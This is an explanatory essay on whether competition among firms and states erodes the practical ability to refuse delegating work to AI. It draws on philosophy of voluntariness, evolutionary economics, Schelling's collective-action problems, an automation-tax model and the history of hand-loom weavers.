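# Competitive pressure and society's ability to refuse to delegate to AI

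## What does it take to control AI by choosing whether to use it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, read medical scans and answer customers, but only after a person or organisation decides to give them the work. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that its output takes effect without a person redoing the work. Refusal means declining to delegate a task or decision, or taking it back later. Many people find this choice reassuring because a program does nothing in a hospital or a bank until somebody installs it, and whoever installed it can remove it.

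A company whose rivals delegate to AI may be unable to keep refusing, even though no law or official requires it to adopt AI. If this happens widely, people could keep the formal right to turn AI down but lose most of what makes that right valuable. Whether this happens is partly a question of evidence, but the evidence is hard to interpret without first deciding what an ability to refuse consists of and who is supposed to have it.

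### The case for control through deployment

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argue that keeping control takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and by "normal" they mean that people should treat it as they have treated other powerful technologies. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology itself determines what a society does with it.

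Their case rests on a sequence of four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. Individual people and firms adopt those products, and adoption then spreads through society, which may require new laws and differently organised firms. Benefits and harms come mostly from the later stages, so a jump in what a model can do in the laboratory changes little until people use it.

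Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting AI to use takes decades. Electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line. People adopt AI even more slowly where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individual outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and most of them relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

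Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so their position does not depend on AI staying weak. They deny that capability has to turn into power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Organisations can limit a system's power by deciding what it may act on. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer lighter forms of oversight to having a human approve every output, which they concede either makes the human "a rubber stamp" or loses out to "a less safe solution". Oversight here means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does while it is in use. Auditors can test a system periodically, monitoring systems can alert a person when behaviour departs from what the operator expected, and a circuit breaker can halt operations past a set threshold.

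The essay also considers competition. Companies have often competed by cutting back on safety, as in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. The essay argues that this ended when regulation made firms pay for their own carelessness, and that the same remedy should work for AI, one sector at a time. It adds that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. It predicts less trouble between countries, because a country that adopts AI recklessly suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. As a precedent, it notes that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power.

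They exclude military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics, so the claim being tested is only about civilian life. This is a large exclusion because refusing to delegate to AI while a rival does so could do the most harm in war.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by the same two authors five months later, restates the core of the thesis, which is that individuals, organisations and policymakers have "many points of leverage" because AI's effects arrive through deployment. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) held to this framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He also urged his audience to set "clear boundaries" on the work they hand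 to AI, which people can do only if they are free to decide what to delegate.

Slow adoption helps the case less than it first seems to, because it gives people longer to decide whether to use AI without ensuring that they can refuse. The 2025 essay cited a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that self-reported use had reached 62% by May 2026. Nearly nine in ten of those users used it every week, but only a quarter did so every day. Daily reliance is therefore still uncommon, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. But slow adoption did not keep electricity optional. It took four decades to remake the factory, and manufacturers today have no practical way to do without it.

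Choosing whether to use AI gives control only to people who are in a position to refuse it. The 2025 guide itself gives some reason to doubt that everyone is. It observes that not using AI has become "somewhat of an active choice", and that people constantly hear they will fall behind without it. It also says that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed arms races instead of benefiting society. A lawyer in such a race may need to use AI to keep up, even if they see no benefit in it.

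### Four kinds of refuser

The claim that "we can always choose not to use it" is hard to assess without knowing who "we" are. At least four parties might refuse: a worker or user, a firm or similar organisation, a state, and humanity as a whole. Their positions differ, as examples from medicine show.

Refusing to use an AI tool becomes difficult when the tool works. Hospitals gave up nothing by turning down a tool for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that it tested well inside the company but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

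Suppose an AI system reads chest scans as accurately as a good radiologist, in seconds and for very little money. A hospital installs it and bases the daily scan quota on its speed. A radiologist who wants to read every scan unaided will miss the quota and eventually lose her job. The hospital may still be able to choose not to use the system, particularly if it is the only hospital in the region and has kept enough trained radiologists.

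If the hospital were instead in a city with five competitors, where insurers send patients wherever the wait is shortest, it could not refuse to use AI. The radiologist might still be able to refuse, if she is senior, in demand, and knows of a small practice that still reads scans without AI. So a worker may be able to refuse when her firm cannot, or the other way round.

The state is in a different position from both because it licenses doctors and medical devices, and a rule that binds every hospital removes the disadvantage a single hospital would suffer by holding back. Refusing still has drawbacks for the state, such as higher health spending and patients who travel abroad. No office could issue such a rule for all of humanity, so for humanity to refuse, every state able to delegate would have to hold back, by treaty or common custom.

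The evidence in the 2025 guide suggests that real medicine was still some way from the situation in the crowded city. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are two years old, which is a long time in this field. The guide credits malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices with preventing irresponsible use, and this explanation is more durable than the figures. Liability and professional codes apply to all doctors, so a cautious doctor loses little to a reckless one. But if courts ever decided that a competent doctor consults AI, malpractice law would penalise doctors who did not.

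### Four tests of a real option

People and institutions have a real choice to refuse AI when they are allowed to refuse, can bear the losses, have the skills and resources to do without it, and can keep refusing while others use it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

The permission condition fails when a law, contract or employer orders the delegation, as the quota in effect does for the radiologist. The affordability condition fails when the refuser cannot bear the cost of refusing. The third condition is fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, records and equipment needed to do a delegated task without the machine. A hospital that has let its last film-readers retire may have permission and money to go back but still be unable to. The last condition is staying power. A hospital might run at a loss for a year on principle but be unable to do so for ten while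 its neighbours take its patients.

Arguments that people remain in control because nobody forces them to use AI are based only on permission to refuse it. Political philosophers have written a good deal about what matters besides permission, usually when discussing labour markets.

In *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply* (2008), Serena Olsaretti holds that people are responsible for a choice only if it is voluntary, and that a choice is not voluntary when someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. She treats freedom separately, as the absence of anyone or anything preventing the act. Two of her examples, which Colburn discusses in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), show the difference. Daisy lives in a city in a desert. Nobody would stop her leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave, but her staying is not voluntary. Wendy lives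 inside a fence that no one can cross, but she is content there and the fence is not why she stays. She therefore stays voluntarily, even though she is not free to leave. Like Daisy, a firm that adopts AI because it would otherwise close is free to refuse, but its choice is not voluntary.

Olsaretti wants an objective standard for how bad an alternative must be to count as unacceptable, and suggests well-being. Under a subjective standard, a guest who found every drink but champagne unacceptable could disown responsibility for drinking the champagne. Colburn's stricter test requires that the loss be greater than one could reasonably expect a person to bear, and that each alternative be bad on its own merits, so an option does not become unacceptable because another is far more profitable.

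This limit matters for AI because people use the phrase "forced to adopt" loosely. A company that would earn somewhat less by refusing still has a real option to refuse. The account was developed for people, and a company has no well-being of its own, but bankruptcy affects the well-being of its owners and staff.

Colburn also considers what people believe about their options. A bank manager opens the safe at gunpoint, not knowing that the gun is empty. She could have resisted safely but didn't know it, so she did not act voluntarily. A manager who buys an AI system because everyone has wrongly told her that refusal means ruin may be in the same situation. Surveys in which executives report having no choice are therefore weak evidence that they have none.

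One objection is that an option with severe consequences is still an option. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that other people's actions make my choice non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. Rivals who buy AI violate nobody's rights, so on Nozick's account the hospital that gives in and buys it too has chosen voluntarily, however grim the alternative. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that this rights-based definition contains fatal mistakes and that libertarian defences of the unrestrained market depend on it. Daisy's case illustrates the problem. No one has wronged her, yet she stays only because leaving would kill her. Whether others acted within their rights affects whom she may blame, but not whether she could survive leaving.

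Another reply to the objection does not depend on what "voluntary" means. People control a technology by choosing whether to use it only if their judgement of what is best affects what happens. For example, a hospital might install the scan-reader whatever its doctors thought of it, because refusing would harm the hospital too much for their objections to matter. The hospital would still have the option to refuse, but its doctors' judgement would not affect the outcome. The objector does have a fair point that the harm from refusing ranges from trivial to ruinous, so anyone who claims that control has been lost needs to show how great that harm is in the case at hand.

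### Losing the alternative, and losing it together

Affordability and permission concern the refuser's situation today, but fallback capacity changes over time. It can be lost through what the social critic Ivan Illich, in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), called a radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the supply of a product. If only one brand of soft drink is on sale, a thirsty person can still drink water. In a radical monopoly, one type of product becomes the way to meet a need and squeezes out what people used to do for themselves. Illich's main example is the car. No law in Los Angeles forbade walking, but the city was laid out for cars, so most destinations were too far to reach on foot. Having a choice between a Ford and a Chevrolet didn't help people who wanted to walk. Similarly, a hospital with five AI suppliers bidding for its business can choose among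 them but may not be able to choose whether to delegate.

Illich describes the change in stages. When funeral homes opened in Mexico's big cities, they struggled to find clients because families still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold burials as a package. The law changed last, when legislators began to make undertakers compulsory. He also reports that owners built, or took full responsibility for building, 32% of one-family homes in Massachusetts in 1945 and 11% in 1970. The tools for building one's own house improved over that period, but building codes, mortgage rules, unions and markets had made it harder to do.

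Illich was a polemicist, so his claims need some discounting. He says little about what people gained from cars or professional builders, and in the same book he predicted that feeding the hungry would increase starvation by 1985. His account of how alternatives disappear does not depend on that forecast. It also includes an observation that applies directly to AI: "Many more people are against cars than are against driving them." Each driver correctly considers the harm from one car negligible, but dislikes the combined effect of everyone's driving, which no single driver can change by walking.

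*The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, gives the best-known example of a group that is not free to do what each of its members is free to do. Ten people are in a locked room with a single key. Any of them could pick it up and open the door, but the door lets out only one person and then stays shut. As it happens, nobody tries. Each person is free to leave, since nothing would stop whoever went for the key, but the ten together are not, because only one can get out. Cohen was writing about workers, any of whom might escape wage labour by opening a small shop, although there was room for only a few shops. He called this condition collective unfreedom. Philosophers still disagree about whether a group can be unfree when none of its members is, but the structure of the example is clear enough without settling that question.

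Competition over AI can produce the reverse structure. If the door were so heavy that it moved only when all ten people pushed, they could leave only together. Similarly, joint refusal, by all the relevant rivals, may be possible when unilateral refusal, by one actor, is not. Six hospitals in a city might all do well reading scans without AI if all six did so, but any one that tried it alone would lose its patients. Someone who says "society could simply decide not to" and a hospital director who says "I have no choice" can therefore both be right.

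Cohen's original room also has a counterpart here. One clinic in the city might prosper by advertising that a human reads every scan, since some patients will pay extra for that. Few patients want this, however, so the clinic's success depends on other clinics not competing for them, and six such clinics would fail. As Cohen's example shows, one clinic's success in refusing AI is not evidence that they all could refuse.

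### The argument in five steps

Put together, these ideas give an argument against the claim that people control AI because they choose whether to deploy it.

1. Delegating gives an edge. A competitive edge is the gain in cost, speed or quality that a delegating actor has over one that does not delegate. Where AI does the job badly, as the sepsis tool did, there is no edge and the argument goes no further.
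2. Rivalry turns the edge into a penalty on refusal. Competitive pressure is the loss an actor suffers from refusing because its rivals delegate. A land registry has no rivals and can ignore the edge for years. A law firm probably cannot.
3. Delegation wears away the means of going back. Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person, a workforce or an organisation after a machine takes over its use. As skills go, and with them the posts in which beginners learned the work, fallback capacity shrinks and a refusal that was once merely expensive becomes impossible.
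4. Joint refusal fails. The rivals might all prefer to hold back together, but each gains by breaking ranks, each may be unable to check on the others, and there may be no authority that covers them all.
5. Those who cannot refuse cannot steer either. Steering means changing the goals, rules or operators of a system that one can no longer do without. A customer who cannot leave has little to threaten a supplier with, and the same may hold for a society and the systems it runs on. At the end of this road lies disempowerment, a lasting condition in which people cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Some researchers think it could come about gradually, with no AI system ever seizing power.

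The argument fails if any of its steps is wrong. If joint refusal works, it hardly matters that no one can refuse alone, and the garment and meatpacking laws are examples of rivals accepting a limit together because a government imposed it on all of them. Deskilling matters mainly because the parties can try again after a failed attempt at joint refusal only while the old skills survive. Once those skills are gone, the parties would have no other way to do the work, even if they all agreed to stop using AI.

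Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI gives its users a competitive edge, and much of the claim that this pressures others to adopt it. They disagree with the rest of the argument because they trust regulators to organize a joint refusal, and because they would point to audits, access limits and circuit breakers as ways to steer AI that don't require anyone to be able to abandon it. The car is an awkward example for both sides. Countries that cannot do without cars still set speed limits and crash standards, so depending on cars has not stopped them from controlling how cars are built and driven. Illich knew about such reforms and thought they made things worse, because safer cars and better roads persuade people to drive more, which leaves even less room for anyone who would rather walk.

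## How does competition make refusal too costly?

Competition can drive firms that refuse to delegate to AI out of a market, however good their reasons, because a firm that keeps spending more than it earns eventually runs out of money. Economists explained this process well before delegation to AI became a concern, using travellers, hockey players and farmers as examples. Their work shows why a hospital director who says "I have no choice" is sometimes right, and offers some ways to check whether that is true.

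### Survival regardless of motive

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) argues that one can predict which firms will survive without knowing what their managers want or understand. Managers face too much uncertainty to identify the most profitable course in advance. Some reason well, some copy other firms and some are lucky, but regardless, firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear.

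Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the travellers knew and none changed course. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the traffic would be there instead.

Suppose AI makes contract review cheaper, and half the law firms in a city use it. Among the other firms, one partner might distrust the software, another might want juniors to learn the work, and a third might never have heard of it. Clients who care about price leave all three firms. Some years later, most surviving firms delegate contract review to AI, although perhaps no partner has changed their mind. Alchian's prediction is about the mix of firms, so a survey of managers' opinions could miss the change.

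A firm competes only against the rivals it actually has. Alchian writes that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." A law firm therefore does not need the lowest possible costs. If none of its competitors delegates work to AI, it loses no clients by refusing to do so.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian in 1953. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, Alchian expected relatively good firms to survive, while Friedman expected the firms that survived selection to behave as if they had maximised their profits. If Friedman were right, any firm that turned down a profitable technology would eventually fail.

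Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a dissertation he finished in 1964. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter recalls building simple formal models of an industry evolving under competition and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several key issues Friedman had not mentioned. In a dictionary entry, *Competition and Selection* (1987), Winter described the idea that firms must maximise profit to survive as an informal "crutch" for standard economic theory.

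Whether competition drives out firms that refuse AI depends partly on how firms are funded. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) found that if firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, the more profitable ones drive out the rest under reasonable conditions. This result can fail once firms raise money from investors who disagree about the firms' prospects. Investors with mistaken beliefs may grow richer and keep funding less profitable firms indefinitely. A firm that refuses AI could therefore survive with a patient backer. But investors who overrate AI could also keep loss-making adopters in business, and the adopters' low prices would hurt firms that refuse, whether or not AI has made the adopters more efficient.

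Blume and Easley also quote Winter and his collaborator Richard Nelson, who object that the ranking of strategies by profit can change with market conditions. For example, a clinic can prosper by having people read every scan, but only while few other clinics do the same.

Selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics* describes models in which competition took a very long time to settle, and in which weaker strategies often survived if they became established early. Large organisations may have institutional advantages that protect them even when they compete badly. Alchian's modest claim still holds despite Winter's criticism, since firms that do worse than their rivals still tend to shrink. But this tendency is no reason to expect every organisation that refuses to delegate to AI to fail, or to fail soon.

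### When the payoff depends on everyone else

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a hockey stick. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes a Newsweek report on why other players still went without helmets. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish but said he did so "because the other guys don't" wear them, adding that everyone would wear one if the league required it. Another, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he had not. When players vote by secret ballot, they almost always favour a rule making helmets compulsory, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005).

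Schelling studied either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each way. In one case, the same choice is better for each person whatever the others do, yet if everyone makes it, all are worse off than if everyone had made the opposite one. With two people this is the prisoner's dilemma. With many people, it also matters how many must resist that choice to end up better off than if everyone made it, even while the rest take advantage of them. If a few firms are enough, they can agree to refuse AI and ignore the rest, but if nearly all firms have to take part, a handful of defectors can ruin the agreement.

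He distinguishes this from cases in which people are stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes. In those cases an agreement needs no enforcement, because each person wants to switch once they expect the others to. Some use of AI may be like this. If accountants use AI mainly because they think clients expect it, a public agreement to stop might be enough. If AI also cuts their costs, each accountant gains by breaking the agreement, and the profession needs a contract or a law to enforce it.

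A rule can also change how people judge those who refuse. Schelling points out that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a hospital that refuses AI on its own may look backward in a way that it would not if a regulator required every hospital to refuse.

### The treadmill

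In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described how new technology puts farmers on a treadmill. According to an international assessment of agriculture on the Weltagrarbericht website, farmers who adopt a cheaper or more productive method early make a windfall, because prices still reflect everyone else's higher costs. As others follow, total output rises and prices fall. Farmers still using the old method are paid less but their costs haven't fallen, so they have to adopt the new one or eventually give up. CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) uses Cochrane's model to explain the long decline in farm prices, which happens because supply generally grows faster than demand.

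The following example uses made-up numbers. Each producer sells the same amount, and a unit costs 100 to make without AI and 80 with it. The price falls linearly as more producers adopt AI, from 110 when none have to 88 when all have.

| Share of producers that have adopted | Price | Refuser's profit per unit | Adopter's profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 10 | 30 (for the first to adopt) |
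| 25% | 104.5 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| 45% | 100.1 | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| 75% | 93.5 | −6.5 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 88 | −12 (for the last to refuse) | 8 |

Adopting is worth 20 per unit in every row, but the effect of refusing depends on how many producers have adopted. Early on, a refuser still makes a profit, but a smaller one than adopters make. Once about 45% of producers have adopted, it loses money on every unit it sells. It is still allowed to refuse, but it can no longer afford to. Competition puts the same kind of pressure on oversight, because a firm that pays people to check its AI's work has higher costs than one that does not.

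When everyone has adopted, each producer earns 8, less than the 10 each earned before anyone adopted. An agreement not to adopt would be hard to reach and keep, though. If there were 100 producers, at least 91 would have to refuse before the refusers earned more than 8 each. The nine outside the agreement would then each earn about 28, so every member would have a strong reason to leave.

In this example, the profit that producers lose goes to buyers, so it is not a loss to society. Buyers pay 22 less per unit, of which 20 comes from lower costs and 2 from producers' profits. Refusers would be under pressure even if producers as a group lost nothing. If the price fell only to 90, adopters would end up earning 10, as before, but refusers would still lose money once half the producers had adopted.

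Economists dispute whether real farmers lost as a group. Debertin (2001), in *Are American Farmers Better Off as a Result of Technology Gains?*, reports a calculation by the economist Tweeten that they gained. Between 1910–14 and 1999, farm productivity in the United States rose almost fourfold, while the prices farmers received, relative to the prices they paid, fell to 36% of their earlier level. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 42%. In Debertin's own figures, which cover 1949 to 1994, productivity rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level and relative prices fell to a third of theirs, for a loss of about 16%. The answer evidently depends on the period and the data series. In either case, a farmer who kept the old methods would have faced the lower prices without the higher productivity.

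Farmers who want to adopt new technology also need the means to do so. The share of American farmers who were Black fell from 14% in 1920 to 4% in 1969. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) uses the technology treadmill to help explain this decline, and argues that discriminatory policies on land, education and financial assistance worsened Black farmers' position.

### The AI Layoff Trap

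In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the case and asks why firms would keep cutting jobs if they could all see that laid-off workers stop being customers.

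Their model has *N* identical firms in one industry. Each firm chooses *α*, the share of its tasks to hand from workers to AI. Four quantities determine the result:

- *s* is the saving on each automated task, which equals the wage *w* minus the cost of having AI do it.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the industry loses for each automated task. It equals *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *λ* is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products and *η* is the share of lost wages that laid-off workers get back from new jobs or benefits.
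- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on to tasks that suit AI less well.
- *N* matters because the firms divide the industry's revenue equally, so each bears only 1/*N* of any fall in spending.

A firm that automates one more task saves *s*, pays *kα* to integrate the AI, and loses *ℓ*/*N* in revenue. It keeps going until the gain runs out, which happens at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

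If the firms instead chose a single rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of spending and stop at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two rates is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. These formulas apply as long as both rates lie between 0 and 1.

The paper's illustrative figures put AI's cost at 30% of the wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. With the wage set to 1, this gives *s* = 0.7 and *ℓ* = 0.35. Taking *k* = 1, the results are:

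| Number of firms | Share of tasks the firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 points |
| 10 | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 points |

A firm with no competitors bears all the damage that its automation does to its market, so it automates only as much as is best for it. As the number of firms grows, the automated share approaches 70%, twice the 35% that would be best for them. With ten firms, the excess automation eliminates about four fifths of the profit they could have added by stopping at 35%. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because each firm's best automation rate is the same whatever its rivals do.

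In the model, the gap widens if AI also produces more per task than a worker does. Each firm then expects to take customers from the others by automating further. They all do this, so market shares don't change. Falling wages narrow the gap, because laying off a lower-paid worker removes less spending, but they do not close it.

A universal basic income and a tax on profits both fail in the model, because neither changes how much automation is most profitable for a firm. The basic income adds the same amount to spending however much a firm automates. The tax takes the same fraction of profits at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Retraining narrows the gap, because workers who find good jobs keep spending. Giving workers a share of profits also narrows it, but in the baseline, where workers spend only part of their income on the industry's products, even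 giving them all the profits would not close it.

Voluntary agreements work poorly for the reasons Schelling gave. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would still automate 17.5 points too much, because they would ignore the damage to the other five. Each firm in the agreement would also gain by cheating, and firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated.

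A tax on each automated task does work. The right rate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 of the wage with ten firms, which charges each firm for the spending its rivals lose. The firms then stop automating at 35% of tasks. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as more workers recovered their incomes. If only one country imposed the tax, automation might move abroad.

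Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that only this tax can fix the problem, which is somewhat too strong. By their own formulas, the gap also disappears if laid-off workers recover all their lost income. They consider full recovery unlikely because workers in past layoffs suffered large, lasting earnings losses. Their list of remedies also omits a legal cap on automation, which in the model would produce the same rate of automation as the tax if the government could enforce it.

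The model deals with lost consumer demand, not loss of control over AI. In it, AI does its tasks as intended, nobody's skills decay, and no firm comes to depend on a system it cannot direct. The model also doesn't show that refusal is ruinous. One refuser among ten firms would give up profit worth about 0.22 of a wage per task, and whether it could survive that depends on how profitable it was to begin with. The model is useful for the question of refusal because it shows that firms can all foresee a shared loss and still have no individual reason to hold back.

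The baseline assumes that an industry receives half of its workers' spending, but few industries receive that much. If the figure were 5%, the gap with ten firms would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to about 3. The rest of the lost spending would hit other industries, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that modelling a single industry understates the problem for the whole economy. The baseline also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but this makes little difference. If they spent half, ten firms would automate 63.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%.

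Much more depends on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. If they all move into work that pays equally well, the gap is zero, and if the new work pays better, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale their argument needs, and call their finding "a structural vulnerability". They suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support.

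The conclusion that excess automation harms both workers and owners also depends on measuring incomes and profits in money. In the basic model, output stays constant and the price adjusts until everything sells, so when spending falls, prices fall. The calculation leaves out buyers whose incomes come from elsewhere, who would gain from the lower prices.

### Where the pressure is weak

The price example also shows that a refuser can hold out if AI's cost advantage is small. In the example, the price falls by 1.1 for every 1 that AI takes off costs. If that ratio holds, a refuser still makes a profit after everyone else has adopted AI, as long as AI saves less than about 9 of the original cost of 100. The refuser's margin is thinner, but some owners would accept that.

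A refuser can survive if enough loyal customers will pay extra for work done by people. When everyone else uses AI, the market price is 88 and the refuser needs 100 to break even, so these customers would have to pay about 14% more. That is realistic for some portraits and perhaps for some therapy, but it seems unlikely for payroll processing, where few buyers know or care how the work gets done.

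Market power also protects firms that refuse to delegate to AI. A sole supplier has no lower-cost rivals to push its price down, so it can keep earning 10 per unit and forgo the extra 20 from delegating. It may still want the 20, and in the layoff model a lone firm automates 35% of its tasks. A monopolist can therefore afford to refuse, but that doesn't make refusal likely, and monopoly usually means higher prices for customers.

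If a rule stops every producer from adopting AI, they face no pressure to adopt it, because the price stays at 110 and each earns 10. But buyers pay 22 more per unit than they would under full adoption, so they have a reason to oppose the rule or to buy from a producer it doesn't cover.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general theory he called military-economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition restricts societies to certain technological paths because societies that stray lose ground to rivals. He also argued that people who stress the force of technology and people who stress human choice can both be right under different conditions, above all at different scales of analysis. For example, one hospital's decision about AI may depend on its director's temperament, while the pattern across all hospitals over thirty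 years may depend much more on costs. Where economic and military rivalry is weak, Dafoe's theory gives little reason to expect any particular path.

### Is full automation inevitable?

Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is "the full automation of the economy", draws a much bolder conclusion in its post *The future of AI is already written*, which Luke Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*. Mechanize argues that AI agents able to replace workers entirely are bound to appear because they will be far more useful than tools that only assist workers. In its view, people can choose only whether to hasten this or wait for someone else to do it.

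Mechanize uses history to suggest that societies with similar problems end up with similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both developed irrigation, currency and tax bureaucracies. Mechanize also argues that societies restrain a technology only when something else does the job nearly as well. They could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Mechanize thinks AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect, and expects any nation that declines it to fall far behind. Narayanan and Kapoor drew a more reassuring lesson from the same two technologies, taking nuclear power as evidence that countries do not race over every technology.

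Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies that people in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys but never built carts, even though the Maya had good roads. He also points to renewable energy, which subsidies and early investors kept going for years until it could compete with fossil fuels. He objects that nothing could count against Mechanize's theory, because Mechanize can dismiss any technology that a society turned down as not decisive enough. He also notes that Mechanize is trying to recruit scarce engineers, which it wouldn't need to do if the outcome were already settled.

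The point about recruitment is a fair comment on motives, but a company can speed up something that would have happened anyway. The missing carts fit Alchian's account well. If the neighbouring states had no carts either, none of them lost anything by doing without. The example counts against Mechanize's claim that history runs on a fixed course, because it shows that a useful invention can go unused for centuries, but it doesn't show that a society could have kept refusing carts once a rival started using them.

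Renewable energy is a better example for Drago, but it doesn't show people refusing a cheaper technology, because governments and investors made it cheap enough to compete. Drago wants the same for AI that helps people do their jobs, though he says only that such AI "may" be able to compete with full automation. He also thinks the chance to do this could pass, because the market for these tools depends on ordinary people still having money to spend.

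By distinguishing nuclear power from nuclear weapons, Mechanize concedes that whether a technology can be controlled depends on how large an advantage it gives. For many tasks, nobody yet knows how large an advantage full automation will have over a person with good tools. Even a large advantage makes full automation inevitable only while the conditions of competition stay fixed. In Alchian's story, only the drivers on the road with petrol keep going, but people decide where to sell petrol. Taxes, liability rules and subsidies likewise affect which firms survive. To show that full automation is inevitable, Mechanize would have to show that nobody can change those conditions for all the rivals at once, and the similarities between Aztec and Spanish cities are not evidence of that.

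## What happened to people who refused to automate?

People refused labour-saving machines two centuries before AI, and historians and economists have documented in some detail what happened to those who did. British hand-loom weavers and a London futures exchange faced strong competition from rivals that automated, while New York's newspaper typesetters and the American telephone company AT&T faced much less. In the fifth case, machine tools, it is doubtful that competition drove the decision at all.

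### The hand-loom weavers

In the 1780s new spinning mills flooded Britain with cheap cotton yarn, which weavers turned into cloth on hand looms at home. Manufacturers supplied the yarn and paid the weavers by the piece. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) traces how the trade boomed and then collapsed.

| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
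|---|---|---|---|
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70% as much as a building labourer. Between 1793 and 1817, when yarn was plentiful and weavers were scarce, the average weaver earned about 35% more than a labourer. By the middle of the nineteenth century, hand weavers earned a quarter to a third as much as building labourers.

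Hand weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, long before their employment did. In 1832, when power looms wove more than half of all cotton cloth, there were only about 5% fewer hand weavers than in 1820. A weaver could stay out of the mill for years by accepting less and less for each piece. Cochrane's farmers faced the same pressure when they kept their old methods and prices fell.

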